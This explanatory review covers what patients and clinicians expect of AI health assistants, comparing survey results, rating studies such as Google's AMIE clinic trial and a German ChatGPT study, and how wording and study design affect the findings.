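# What Patients and Clinicians Expect of AI Health Assistants: Trust, Emotional Tone and Useful Information

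## What are AI health assistants, and how are people's expectations of them measured?

An AI health assistant answers people's health questions in conversation or in writing. It is built on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent written replies. People bring these assistants lab results they cannot interpret, symptoms they are unsure about and questions for a coming appointment. Clinicians (physicians, nurses and other licensed professionals who treat patients) encounter the technology when a patient arrives with a chatbot's explanation or when the clinic's own software drafts a reply to a patient's message. Researchers have used very different methods to measure how patients and clinicians think these assistants should behave, and some apparent disagreements between the two groups come from the method.

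### Three kinds of assistant

The most familiar AI health assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, which answer health questions from their training and whatever the user types or uploads. By July 2026, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

A general chatbot does not normally know that the person asking about a cough has asthma. Health assistants that read the user's own records are meant to fill that gap, and large technology companies launched several within a few months. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni) compares five. Verily, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, released Verily Me in late 2025. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI opened a waitlist for a version of ChatGPT that connects to medical records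 and wellness apps (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Within days, Anthropic let paying subscribers in the US link their lab results and health records to Claude (Kahn, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, 2026). On 12 March, Microsoft announced Copilot Health, with access to records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and provider organisations and data from over 50 wearable devices (Gross, Hames and colleagues, *Introducing Copilot Health*, 2026).

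These products work similarly. The user links a hospital account or fitness app, the service imports medications, test results and visit notes, and the model uses them when they are relevant to a question. ChatGPT opened the feature to US adults in July 2026, and by default it asks permission before using connected records in a reply. OpenAI and Microsoft both say that their products are not for diagnosis. The products differ most in how directly they involve clinicians. At Verily Me, licensed providers review users' records and make recommendations. Amazon's Health AI is designed to refer users to clinicians at One Medical, the primary care company Amazon owns, by message, by video or in person, so it falls between a consumer product and a clinic's own service.

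Clinics and hospitals also run assistants themselves, usually inside the patient portal, the website or app where patients see results and write to their care team. Many of these tools draft text for clinicians. WashU IT describes one at Washington University's medical school and its partner BJC HealthCare that reads a patient's message, looks up the relevant parts of the medical record and drafts a reply. A member of the care team edits, approves or discards each draft, and nothing goes to the patient without that review. Clinicians at the Houston hospital system Memorial Hermann (2026) use a similar tool to draft plain-language notes on test results. Vanderbilt Health's assistant helps patients write to their care team by asking a few follow-up questions and then drafting a fuller message for the patient to send.

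Clinic-run systems do not always have clinician oversight, in which a clinician can review and override what the AI says. Ask Emmie, a chatbot that the health-record company Epic built into its MyChart portal, answers patients directly from their charts. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* reported that the care team could not see the conversations when the chatbot launched in 2026. Epic's reason was privacy, since some patients prefer to ask a chatbot about embarrassing symptoms. The boundary between clinic-run and consumer products is also shifting. In September 2026, OpenAI announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*).

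### Expectations, ratings and behaviour

An expectation is what someone wants, whether or not they have seen a particular answer. For example, 72 per cent of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey said it was extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tell them about using AI in their care (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). A rating is the score a person gives to an actual answer. Behaviour is what the person does next, such as following the advice, ignoring it or phoning the clinic.

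People may well want to be told when AI wrote a message and still rate the message lower once they are told. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, sent invented exchanges between a patient and a clinic to members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System, and 1,455 responded. The exchanges were about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians or GPT-3.5 wrote each reply, and the label named a human author, an AI author or no author, sometimes falsely. Respondents were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies on a five-point scale, but 0.13 points less satisfied when the label named AI than when it named a human, whoever had written the reply. A hospital that chose its messages by satisfaction scores alone would drop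 the label, and would fail to meet the expectation of disclosure that most of Pew's respondents hold.

Ratings are also an unreliable guide to behaviour. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Raters often judged the drafts as good as clinicians' own messages or better, particularly for clarity and empathy. In live pilots, however, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Similarly, after OpenAI built a separate space for health conversations, more than 70 per cent of the health conversations among people with access took place outside it.

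### What each study design can show

Opinion surveys are the best source on how common a view is, provided that the sample is sound. Pew's panel consists of randomly selected US adults (Pasquini, 2026, *Methodology*), so its percentages estimate the views of all US adults within a margin of error. Gallup also recruits its panel by random sampling. TechTarget's *73% of patients ask docs for health info* reported from Gallup's panel that 16 per cent of adults say they turn to AI chatbots for health information. The weakness of surveys is that respondents may understand "AI" differently, with one thinking of ChatGPT and another of software that examines X-rays.

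The Duke experiment, by contrast, relied on volunteers, and those who answered were older and better educated than those who did not, so overall satisfaction may differ in other groups. But the researchers assigned replies and labels at random, so comparisons between labels are reliable for the people who took part.

Researchers use interviews to learn the reasons for people's views. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) interviewed patients, primary care providers and supervising physicians to understand the questionnaire scores that patients and providers had given. Interviews with a few dozen volunteers cannot show how common a reason is.

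In a blinded rating study, raters score written answers without knowing who or what wrote them. This removes the effect of the label, but the text itself can reveal its author. Brodeur and colleagues compared lists of possible diagnoses and treatment plans from their AI system, AMIE, with those of the patients' own providers. AMIE tended to write longer lists, which might have revealed their source, so the team cut both lists to the same length and put the plans into one template. Physicians who then guessed the author were right 59 per cent of the time, and the margin of error included 50 per cent, or chance. The drawback of blinding is that patients outside a study usually know whether they are talking to a machine.

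A high satisfaction score does not show that an answer is correct. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated answers to real clinical dilemmas, first knowing the source and then without knowing it. Their satisfaction was about the same both times and did not track the accuracy or relevance of the literature cited.

Who rates an answer matters as much as what the rater knows. A stand-in rater is someone who scores an answer written for another person, such as an online volunteer or a researcher. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies of empathy in AI and human replies. All 15 used stand-in raters, many of them clinicians. In the best-known of these studies, from 2023, licensed professionals compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 195 questions from a public forum, and preferred the chatbot's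 in 78.6 per cent of evaluations. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* lists the limits of that result: the chatbot's answers were much longer, nobody had the patient's full history, and the ratings measure neither patient satisfaction nor health outcomes. The study shows how professionals perceive the empathy in a text, but not whether a worried person would feel it.

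Studies of live use by real patients come closest to practice. In the AMIE study, 100 patients at a Boston clinic typed out their complaint to the system up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched on a shared screen. Their attitudes to AI improved afterwards. But the study had no comparison group, and patients filled in the questionnaire only after the physician had discussed the conversation with them and corrected any errors, so the physician may account for some of the improvement. The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and each needed a computer because the study did not allow phones. Providers returned 61 per cent of their questionnaires, and in about a quarter of those they said they had not had a chance to read the AI's transcript or summary.

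### Reading the numbers

Most ratings use a 1-to-5 scale. On an agreement scale, a reader sees a statement such as "I am satisfied with the interaction" and picks a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers then average the numbers. For example, if ten patients all give answer B a 4, while seven give answer A a 4 and three give it a 5, the averages are 4.0 for B and 4.3 for A. A gap of 0.3, the size Cavalier and colleagues found, can therefore come from three readers in ten rating one answer a point higher. An average can also hide a split, since five 1s and five 5s average 3.0, the same as ten 3s.

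To combine studies that use different scales, researchers need a common unit, usually the standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. In another invented example, one study finds averages of 4.0 for a chatbot and 3.2 for physicians on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1. A second finds 7.0 and 5.4 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2. The standardised mean difference is 0.8 in both studies.

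Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 studies and found an average difference of 0.87 standard deviations in the chatbots' favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.54 to 1.20. They put this at roughly two points on a ten-point scale, which assumes a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Where raters agree more closely, 0.87 means a smaller gap in points. The individual results also varied far more than chance would explain, so 0.87 is an average over quite dissimilar studies.

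An odds ratio compares the odds of a yes-or-no outcome in two groups. The odds are the number of times the outcome happens divided by the number of times it does not. In an invented trial, 60 of 100 patients follow advice that carries a physician's name, and 40 of 100 follow the same advice without one. The odds are 1.5 (60/40) with the name and 0.67 (40/60) without it, so the odds ratio is 2.25, although only 1.5 times as many patients followed the named advice. Reading an odds ratio as "times as likely" exaggerates the effect, and the error grows when the outcome is common. In the forum study, raters judged 45.1 per cent of the chatbot's replies empathetic, against 4.6 per cent of the physicians'. The chatbot's share was 9.8 times as large, but the odds ratio was about 17.

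### Four ways in which two groups can differ

Patients and clinicians may score the same answers differently even when they agree on which is better. If patients give two answers 4.6 and 4.1 while clinicians give them 3.9 and 3.4 (invented figures), the clinicians are harsher markers, but both groups prefer the first answer by half a point. Only a same-answer comparison, in which both groups rate identical material, can reveal this. *A proof-of-concept study for patient use of open notes* reports a small comparison of this kind, in which a brain cancer specialist and one of that specialist's patients scored the same AI answers about a visit note on eight criteria, including accuracy, empathy and actionability (how clearly an answer tells the reader what to do next). Two raters can't represent patients and clinicians in general, but a larger study would also need separate scores for each criterion.

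Rating answers on separate criteria matters because two groups can agree on every quality of an answer and still weigh those qualities differently. Physicians who rated treatment plans in the AMIE study found no significant difference in safety between the AI's plans and the providers', but they scored the providers' plans higher for practicality and cost. Someone who has to pay for the tests would therefore prefer the providers' plans, even if someone who cares most about safety would rate the two equally. The same issue affects the scores that companies publish. OpenAI evaluates its health models with HealthBench, in which physicians write the points a good answer should cover, so the scores reflect how physicians weigh those points.

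Patients and clinicians may also notice different errors. A clinician is more likely to catch a wrong dose or a missing warning. A patient may be the only one who knows that the record is out of date, and OpenAI tells users that a medication can stay listed after they have stopped taking it. The two groups can therefore give similar scores while missing different mistakes, and researchers find out only if they ask raters to mark the errors.

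Finally, patients and clinicians can be wrong about what the other group wants. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll that found patients more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assume, though patients' comfort depends on human oversight. Ratings of AI answers would not have revealed this mismatch, so pollsters have to ask people both what they want and what they think the other group wants.

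### Which model, and when

A rating applies to the model that produced the answer. Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 studies, all of which tested ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the results differed by version. The studies of GPT-3.5 alone gave a standardised mean difference of 0.51, compared with 0.87 overall. Cavalier and colleagues generated their replies in August and September 2023 but did not publish their study until March 2025. The results of the live AMIE study average over two models, because the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through when responses were slow.

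Most published comparisons tested models that their makers have since replaced. By July 2026, ChatGPT was answering health questions with GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users. Scores for accuracy, length and tone are the most likely to be out of date because they depend on how a particular model writes. Views on disclosure or oversight depend less on any one model, but they can also shift. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients will care less about who wrote a message as AI-written replies become ordinary.

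## What do patients and clinicians want AI to do, and what do they assume about each other?

In a survey that Gallup ran with West Health, a nonprofit healthcare group, 56 per cent of American adults who had seen a primary care provider in the past year were comfortable with AI making decisions about their diagnosis or treatment, as long as the provider could change or override them. Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, reports that only 36 per cent of primary care clinicians in a companion survey believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions. The two surveys, published on 10 November 2026, covered 5,330 adults and more than 1,000 primary care physicians, according to Owens and Bettelheim (2026) in *Future of Health Care*, a newsletter from the news company Axios.

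Journalists have described the gap in two incompatible ways. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, compares patients' comfort with doctors' own, while Vaidya compares it with what providers assume about patients. Vaidya's comparison fits the figures, since Yesil puts the gap between patients' openness (56 per cent) and providers' assumptions (36 per cent) at 20 percentage points. The 36 per cent therefore reflects what clinicians assume about patients, and a physician could give that answer whether they like AI or distrust it.

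Owens and Bettelheim report that 89 per cent of the clinicians surveyed had used an AI tool or chatbot for work in the past year. Most often, they looked up medications (78 per cent) and symptoms or conditions (76 per cent), and 53 per cent had used AI to review test results, scans or imaging. Only 20 per cent reported any formal training. Looking up a drug is very different from letting software choose one, so we cannot tell from these figures whether clinicians would accept the arrangement that patients accepted.

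Vaidya reports the 56 per cent as over half of US adults, but it applies only to people with a recent primary care visit. Those who have not seen a provider for years may be less confident that one would step in to correct an AI.

### How far do clinicians misjudge their patients?

The two percentages count different things, so the 20-point gap between them does not measure how wrong clinicians are. The 56 per cent is a share of patients, each answering for themselves, while the 36 per cent is a share of clinicians, each judging a whole group. Suppose that exactly 56 per cent of every clinician's patients are comfortable. If clinicians take "my patients are comfortable" to mean "more than half of them", they should agree, and the 64 per cent who did not agree would be wrong. If they take it to mean "nearly all of them", they should disagree, and the 36 per cent who agreed would be wrong.

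Clinicians also see different groups of patients. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. Among upper-income adults, 86 per cent were open to AI handling prescription refills, compared with 59 per cent of lower-income adults. A physician at a clinic for low-income patients may therefore be right to expect more reluctance than average.

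The option to override the AI may also explain some of the gap. Patients were asked about AI decisions that a provider could reverse, but Yesil reports clinicians' beliefs about AI-driven decisions without mentioning that condition. If Gallup left it out of the clinicians' question, some clinicians were picturing AI with less supervision than their patients had accepted. Pollsters could settle this by asking clinicians how many of every 100 patients would be comfortable, using the same wording they use with patients. Until then, it is reasonable to think that clinicians underestimate patients' comfort with supervised AI, but we can't say by how much.

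### What physicians want patients to use AI for

Physicians have clearer views on what patients should do with AI by themselves. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* drew responses from 1,692 physicians in a range of specialties between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Half of them had been in practice for 20 years or more. The association counted some partly completed questionnaires, so the number of respondents varies by question.

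Most of these physicians assumed that patients were already asking AI about their health, and most thought this acceptable within limits. They saw benefits in patients asking general questions about health and medications. Many did not want patients to use AI for anything that needs clinical judgement, and nearly half said they would never want patients to use it to interpret radiology results (X-rays and other scans) or pathology results (such as biopsy findings). That figure leaves out physicians who dislike the practice but would tolerate it occasionally.

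The line might fall there because some questions have a standard answer. A patient can check on the packet whether a common painkiller is safe with alcohol, but a small nodule on a scan report means something different for a lifelong smoker than for a healthy 25-year-old. A patient who reads an AI explanation of the report at home may be frightened, or wrongly reassured, before anyone from the clinic calls. Drawing the line there puts physicians at odds with the companies that sell record-linked assistants, which use patients' test results.

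In their own work, physicians mostly want AI to help with paperwork and reading. More than 80 per cent of physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Most of their use and enthusiasm was for documentation and summaries. Nearly 40 per cent used it to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024.

Physicians see only part of what patients do with AI. A Medical Economics (2026) article reports that few patients bring what they find online back to the visit. Yet in Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations*, a survey of patients and clinicians by a company that sells information software to hospitals, most clinicians said that they frequently review and use information that patients bring in from AI. Both can be true because each clinician sees many patients. If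 one patient in twenty mentions a chatbot, a physician with twenty appointments a day hears about one a day and can reasonably call that frequent. Physicians' impressions of how patients use AI then come from the patients who choose to mention it, who may be keener or more worried than the rest.

### Which tasks patients would hand over

Pew asked the public about eight healthcare tasks. For each one, people could say they were open to AI doing it alone, open to AI doing it with a final human review, or against any use of AI. Translation was the most popular task, with 52 per cent open to AI with human review, another 26 per cent open to AI alone and 12 per cent against any AI. Solid majorities were also open to AI scheduling appointments. About half or more would let AI analyse and explain scans and lab tests if a human reviewed the work. Support was lower for diagnosis by AI alone and for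 AI deciding insurance claims. Just 5 per cent would let AI decide claims by itself, and 46 per cent did not want it involved at all.

The stakes explain much of this pattern but not all of it, since a wrong translation in a consultation can do more harm than a wrongly refused claim for a cheap test. People may also be thinking about whose interests the AI serves. A separate result fits this idea, though it comes from a vendor's survey. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension*, seven in ten patients were comfortable with AI helping to obtain prior authorisation, the approval that an insurer requires before it will pay for some treatments. There, the AI makes the request for the patient's clinic, while in Pew's question it makes the insurer's decision.

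Patients in the Wolters Kluwer survey were comfortable with much of what physicians most want. Some 73 per cent approved of software that listens to a consultation and writes up the notes, and 63 per cent approved of clinicians using AI to answer patients' emails. But when the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,000 adults in May 2026, 62.9 per cent said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines (*Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, 2026). Majorities also trusted only humans to decide whether a medicine is necessary and to provide emotional support.

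Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey were happy for patients to ask AI general questions about medications, and many patients evidently do, since Gallup describes looking up drugs and symptoms as a routine step before or after a visit for some people. The survey results suggest that both groups accept AI for information about a drug, but that most of the public, at least, wants a person to decide whether to take it and how much.

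Kikuchi reports that a majority of Americans want to be told about the use of AI in their care and want more say over whether it is used. Letting clinicians override the AI's advice doesn't give patients that say, because patients still have no way to refuse the AI.

### Why other polls look more negative

Pew's survey also has a result that looks like the reverse of Gallup's. Asked about AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60 per cent of people were uncomfortable and 30 per cent comfortable. Other polls found similar reluctance. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (2026), a post by Handler, Nair and colleagues for the ARISE research group, put the comfortable share at one in four. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports a poll by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 36 per cent of the public were comfortable with physicians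 using AI in clinical decisions and 49 per cent were not. That 36 per cent is unrelated to the 36 per cent of clinicians in Gallup's survey.

The questions themselves explain much of the difference.

| Source | Who answered | What the question described | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owens and Bettelheim, on Gallup | Adults who had seen a primary care provider in the past year | AI makes diagnosis or treatment decisions, and the provider can change or override them | 56% comfortable |
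| Yam and colleagues, on Pew | US adults | AI in one's own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment | 30% comfortable, 60% uncomfortable |
| Medical Economics, on Annenberg | US adults | Physicians use AI instead of relying solely on clinical experience | 36% comfortable, 49% not |
| Handler and colleagues | Americans | A doctor's use of AI | About 25% comfortable |

The news report *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) describes the Pew item as asking about a provider who "relied on" AI for diagnosis and treatment. Gallup's question appears to give AI more power, since the AI makes the decision, while in Pew's a human provider is still in charge. Yet nearly twice as many people were comfortable with Gallup's scenario. The most likely reason is that Gallup's phrase "change or override" tells respondents that someone still checks the AI, whereas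 "relied on" can suggest a provider who has stopped checking.

Annenberg's wording has the opposite effect. "Instead of" sets AI against the physician's experience, which people generally value. In the same survey, 90 per cent had confidence in their own primary care doctors as a source of health information, compared with about two thirds for agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration. Someone who would welcome AI as a second opinion might well reject it as a replacement. Trust in doctors may also have raised Gallup's figure. An override is more reassuring when people trust the person who holds it, and Gallup's respondents had all seen a primary care provider recently.

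Pew's survey provides the best evidence that oversight matters, because it asked the same people about AI doing medical work with and without a human making the final review. They were more willing to see AI do the work with that review, and the report's title reflects this by presenting Americans as open to AI but wanting humans to make the final calls. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* emphasizes the most negative results from the same data, though neither headline is false.

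Still, no one has isolated the effect of the wording. The polls also differ in their samples and answer options, and about 10 per cent of Pew's respondents chose neither comfortable nor uncomfortable. A split-ballot experiment would isolate the effect by randomly giving half of one sample Gallup's question and the other half Pew's, then comparing the answers. If the gap stayed near 26 points, the wording would be responsible for nearly all of it.

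Wording probably has so much influence because many people have not made up their minds. When United States of Care (2025), a health policy nonprofit, asked patients how they felt about AI in healthcare, 26 per cent said they were optimistic, 27 per cent uncertain, 26 per cent concerned, 17 per cent comfortable and 15 per cent excited. These shares add up to more than 100, so some people evidently gave more than one answer. Someone who is both optimistic and concerned can honestly answer yes or no depending on how a pollster words the question.

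### Which expectations are older than today's assistants

Pew first asked in 2022 whether using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment would make patients' health better or worse. The national result has barely changed since, even though AI has improved rapidly and spread to hundreds of millions of users. In June 2026, 37 per cent expected better health, 36 per cent worse and 26 per cent not much difference.

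The total held steady, but younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share expecting worse outcomes rose from 29 per cent to 45 per cent. Among those aged 65 and over, the share expecting better outcomes rose by 8 points to 42 per cent. Pessimism also rose by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 points among Black adults. Expectations differ more by income than by age, with 55 per cent of upper-income adults expecting AI to improve patients' health, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults.

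Surveys conflict on age. Wolters Kluwer found that patients aged 55 and over were generally less comfortable than younger ones with clinicians using AI for particular jobs, whereas Pew found that older adults are more hopeful. The surveys again asked different questions. A retired person might expect AI to help medicine as a whole and still dislike software listening in on an appointment, and a young person might be used to chatbots but pessimistic about what hospitals will do with them. Pew's sample is sounder, but its question does not measure comfort with a specific tool.

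Physicians have become more positive about AI. The share of those surveyed by the American Medical Association who said it gives them an advantage in caring for patients rose from 65 per cent in 2023 to over three quarters in 2026. The public's trend is less clear. *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that 42 per cent of 1,007 adults polled by Ohio State University's medical centre were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52 per cent when the poll first ran in 2024. Vaidya, however, describes patients surveyed by Gallup as becoming more comfortable with it. People may be growing warier of AI in medicine in general but more willing to accept it under supervision, though no poll has followed the same respondents on both questions.

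### Real differences and mistaken beliefs

Patients are mistaken about clinicians too, and underestimate how many use AI. In the Annenberg poll, 41 per cent of the public thought their physician was already using AI. In the 2026 surveys, more than 80 per cent of physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association and 89 per cent of primary care clinicians surveyed by Gallup said they used it at work. The comparison is rough because the Annenberg poll is older and some of the remaining 59 per cent may have been unsure. Even so, many patients who say they would be uncomfortable with a doctor using AI probably already have one who does.

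Clinicians seem to underestimate patients' comfort with AI only when it works under supervision. Pew's and Verasight's results support clinicians who expect patients to refuse AI that acts alone. Yesil argues that workflows that don't make human oversight explicit and a lack of staff training hold adoption back, rather than patients' fear. The point about oversight fits the evidence well, but the claim about fear is too strong, since 60 per cent of Americans say they are uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment.

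Physicians are more optimistic than the public about the benefits of AI. More than three quarters of physicians see an advantage for patient care, while 37 per cent of the public expects better health. The questions differ, since a physician can find AI useful without believing that it changes patients' outcomes, but wording alone cannot explain a gap of some 40 points. Physicians have also used the tools at work and seen how much time they save, while most patients see only the results, if they notice AI at all.

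Physicians and the public also disagree about using AI to interpret test results, though less than it first appears. Nearly half of physicians would never want patients to interpret scans or biopsies with AI, while about half or more of the public is open to AI analysing and explaining results. But the public's answer assumes that a human reviews the work, and the physicians' answer concerns patients using AI alone. Physicians do not object to all use of AI to read results, since half of the primary care clinicians Gallup surveyed had used it that way themselves. The two groups still disagree about what a patient may do with a result before a clinician has looked at it, as when a biopsy report arrives in the portal outside office hours. Neither survey covered both groups' views on that situation.

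Physicians and the public share concerns about AI's effect on patient privacy and the patient-physician relationship. Physicians told the American Medical Association that these two effects concerned them most. In the online version of Pew's report, Pasquini (2026) found that 47 per cent of the public expect AI to make the relationship between patients and their doctors worse, while 10 per cent expect it to improve. About half also expect health information to become less secure.

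## Do patients and clinicians judge the same AI conversation or answer alike?

In polls, patients and clinicians may be picturing different kinds of AI. Asking both to rate the same answer avoids this problem. In the two studies that allow the most direct comparison, patients gave the AI lower scores than physicians did, although patients might be expected to be more generous because they know less about what can go wrong.

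### An AI interview before a clinic visit

Brodeur and colleagues tested Google's AMIE at the Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Patients could take part if they had an urgent care appointment about a single complaint and clinic staff had ruled out an emergency. The team excluded pregnant patients and people seeking mental health care. Of the 114 people who started a conversation, 100 finished, and the results cover the 98 who went on to see a provider. About two thirds were women, half were White and a quarter were Black. Chatbot use varied, with 38 per cent using them less than once a month or never and 37 per cent using them several times a week. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

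AMIE first asked what was wrong, then chose each question based on which conditions seemed likely so far. It summarised the patient's account and invited corrections. It then offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the provider, along with next steps if the patient wanted them, and answered any remaining questions. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke up in three. In one of these, AMIE had mistaken a patient's past operation for a future one.

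The provider due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary. Providers who had read them completed 44 questionnaires. In 75 per cent of these, they rated the material helpful, in 64 per cent they agreed that they trusted the information, and in 57 per cent they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the appointment. In interviews, providers compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. They also said that patients arrived with their story already organised, which left more of the visit for discussion.

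A separate panel of eight internists judged the conversations. Three of them read each transcript, and the team used the median score. None of them rated a conversation they had supervised. Patients answered four of the same questions soon after their chat, though not always on the same scale.

| What AMIE did | What a 5 meant for physicians | What a 5 meant for patients | Conversations with a median of 5 from physicians (of 98) |
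|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed the patient's concerns | Looked for concerns, acknowledged them and tried to address them | Did this perfectly | 98 |
| Checked the patient's understanding | Confirmed what the patient knew and understood | Did this perfectly | 96 |
| Showed empathy | Extremely empathic | Did this perfectly | 92 |
| Protected the patient's welfare | Was respectful and sensitive, and ensured comfort, safety and dignity | The same | 96 |

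Patients gave lower scores on all four, although most chose one of the top two scores. Physicians were also more positive about how well AMIE built a relationship with the patient, with a median score of 5 for 85 of the 98 conversations.

### Why physicians might score it higher

The wording of the scales explains part of the gap. A physician could give a 5 if AMIE looked for the patient's concerns and tried to deal with them, but a patient could give a 5 only if they thought it had done so perfectly. A physician and a patient with the same opinion could therefore give a 5 and a 4. But both groups used the same scales for welfare and for building a relationship, and physicians gave higher scores on those too.

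Using medians also made the panel look more enthusiastic than its members were. If each physician independently has an 80 per cent chance of giving a conversation a 5, at least two of the three will do so about 90 per cent of the time, making the median 5. Patients' scores, however, were counted individually.

The panel was not independent of the project either. The initials of all eight physicians match those of co-authors of the paper, and some had supervised other patients' conversations. They also knew from the wording of the questions that they were rating an AI. People who have worked on a system may judge it leniently even when they try to be fair.

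Reading a conversation also differs from taking part in one. A transcript leaves out the delays that led the team to change models halfway through and the trouble some patients had logging in and sharing their screens. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed a long time, partly because they typed slowly. Patients had also come with a problem they wanted solved, but AMIE was instructed to leave treatment to the provider. Patients rated it lower on involving them in treatment decisions and on providing a suitable plan, which may have affected their other scores.

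Brodeur and colleagues suggest that physicians and patients also compared AMIE with different things. Research shows that physicians often miss important parts of a patient's history and interrupt within seconds, so a system that asks about everything and never interrupts may look excellent to them. A patient may instead compare AMIE with a good conversation with their own doctor. Earlier research on ordinary consultations also found little agreement between patients' and physicians' ratings of the same encounter, so the mismatch is not unique to AI.

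The AMIE study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a fairly simple addition could. Other patients could read the transcripts and score them on the physicians' scale. If their scores were as positive as the physicians', the experience of chatting would probably explain much of the gap. If they were as reserved as the original patients', it would be more likely that patients and physicians expect different things.

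### Doubts about the chatbot, warmer feelings about AI

Patients rated AMIE highly for being polite, listening and putting them at ease, but fewer than half agreed that it would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half agreed that it was honest and trustworthy. Fewer than 10 per cent gave an unfavourable answer to either question, and an unusually large share were neutral.

A neutral answer on confidentiality was reasonable, because a physician watched the screen as the patient typed, the provider received the transcript, and the research team sent it to Google for analysis after removing identifying details. The 20 patients interviewed also raised privacy, and patients wanted to know more about how their data reached the provider. Trust was lower than in earlier AMIE studies, where actors played the patients. Actors reveal nothing about their own health, so they have less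 reason to worry about who sees the conversation.

Patients' attitudes to AI in general nevertheless improved. The team measured them with a standard questionnaire before the chat, after it and after the appointment. Patients rated how far they agreed with statements such as that AI is dangerous, or that they were impressed by what it can do. After the chat, they found AI more useful and less worrying, and both improvements remained after the appointment.

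These two findings are compatible, because someone can finish the conversation more impressed by AI and still be unsure what happens to the transcript. The questions about honesty and confidentiality were about AMIE itself, and patients answered them only once, so the study cannot show whether trust in AMIE rose or fell. Most patients said they would be completely happy to use it again.

### When both groups only read the answers

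An older study lets us check whether taking part in the conversation explains the gap, because neither group had done so. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) used 100 real questions that patients had sent to physicians through a German website, 20 each from trauma surgery, general surgery, paediatrics, internal medicine, and ear, nose and throat medicine. The website's physicians had already answered them. In August 2023, the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT (GPT-4), asking it to write as a physician would. They removed phrases that revealed the author and had patients and specialists rate both sets of answers blind.

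The patients were 64 people recruited mainly at a hospital and in its outpatient department. The specialists were 15 physicians, three in each field, who rated only answers to questions in their own specialty. Both groups scored how empathetic or friendly each answer was and whether it would have helped them. Only the specialists scored correctness and judged whether an answer contained potentially harmful advice. All the raters were stand-ins to some extent, and the specialists had to guess what would help someone without medical training.

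Specialists gave ChatGPT 4.49 out of 5 for empathy, while patients gave it 4.18. For usefulness, specialists' scores averaged about 4.5, compared with 4.04 from patients. Patients also gave lower scores than clinicians in the AMIE study, but here both groups only read the answers. Taking part in the conversation may still have lowered patients' scores in Boston, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

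The German study also collected ratings of answers written by humans, while the AMIE study collected conversation ratings only for the AI. Patients gave the website's physicians 2.70 for empathy and specialists gave them 3.07. Patients scored everything they read lower than specialists did, but ChatGPT's lead over the physicians was practically the same in both groups, at 1.48 points among patients and 1.42 among specialists. Without similar ratings of a human interview, the AMIE study can't show whether the Boston patients were harsh on the AI in particular or would have rated a nurse or physician harshly too.

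The gap between patients and specialists may also be smaller than it looks. The 64 patients submitted 200 sets of ratings, so those who submitted more had more influence on the average. When each patient counted once, women rated ChatGPT's empathy at 4.46 and men at 4.14. That puts the average patient at about 4.3, less than 0.2 points below the specialists.

### Replies to patients' own messages

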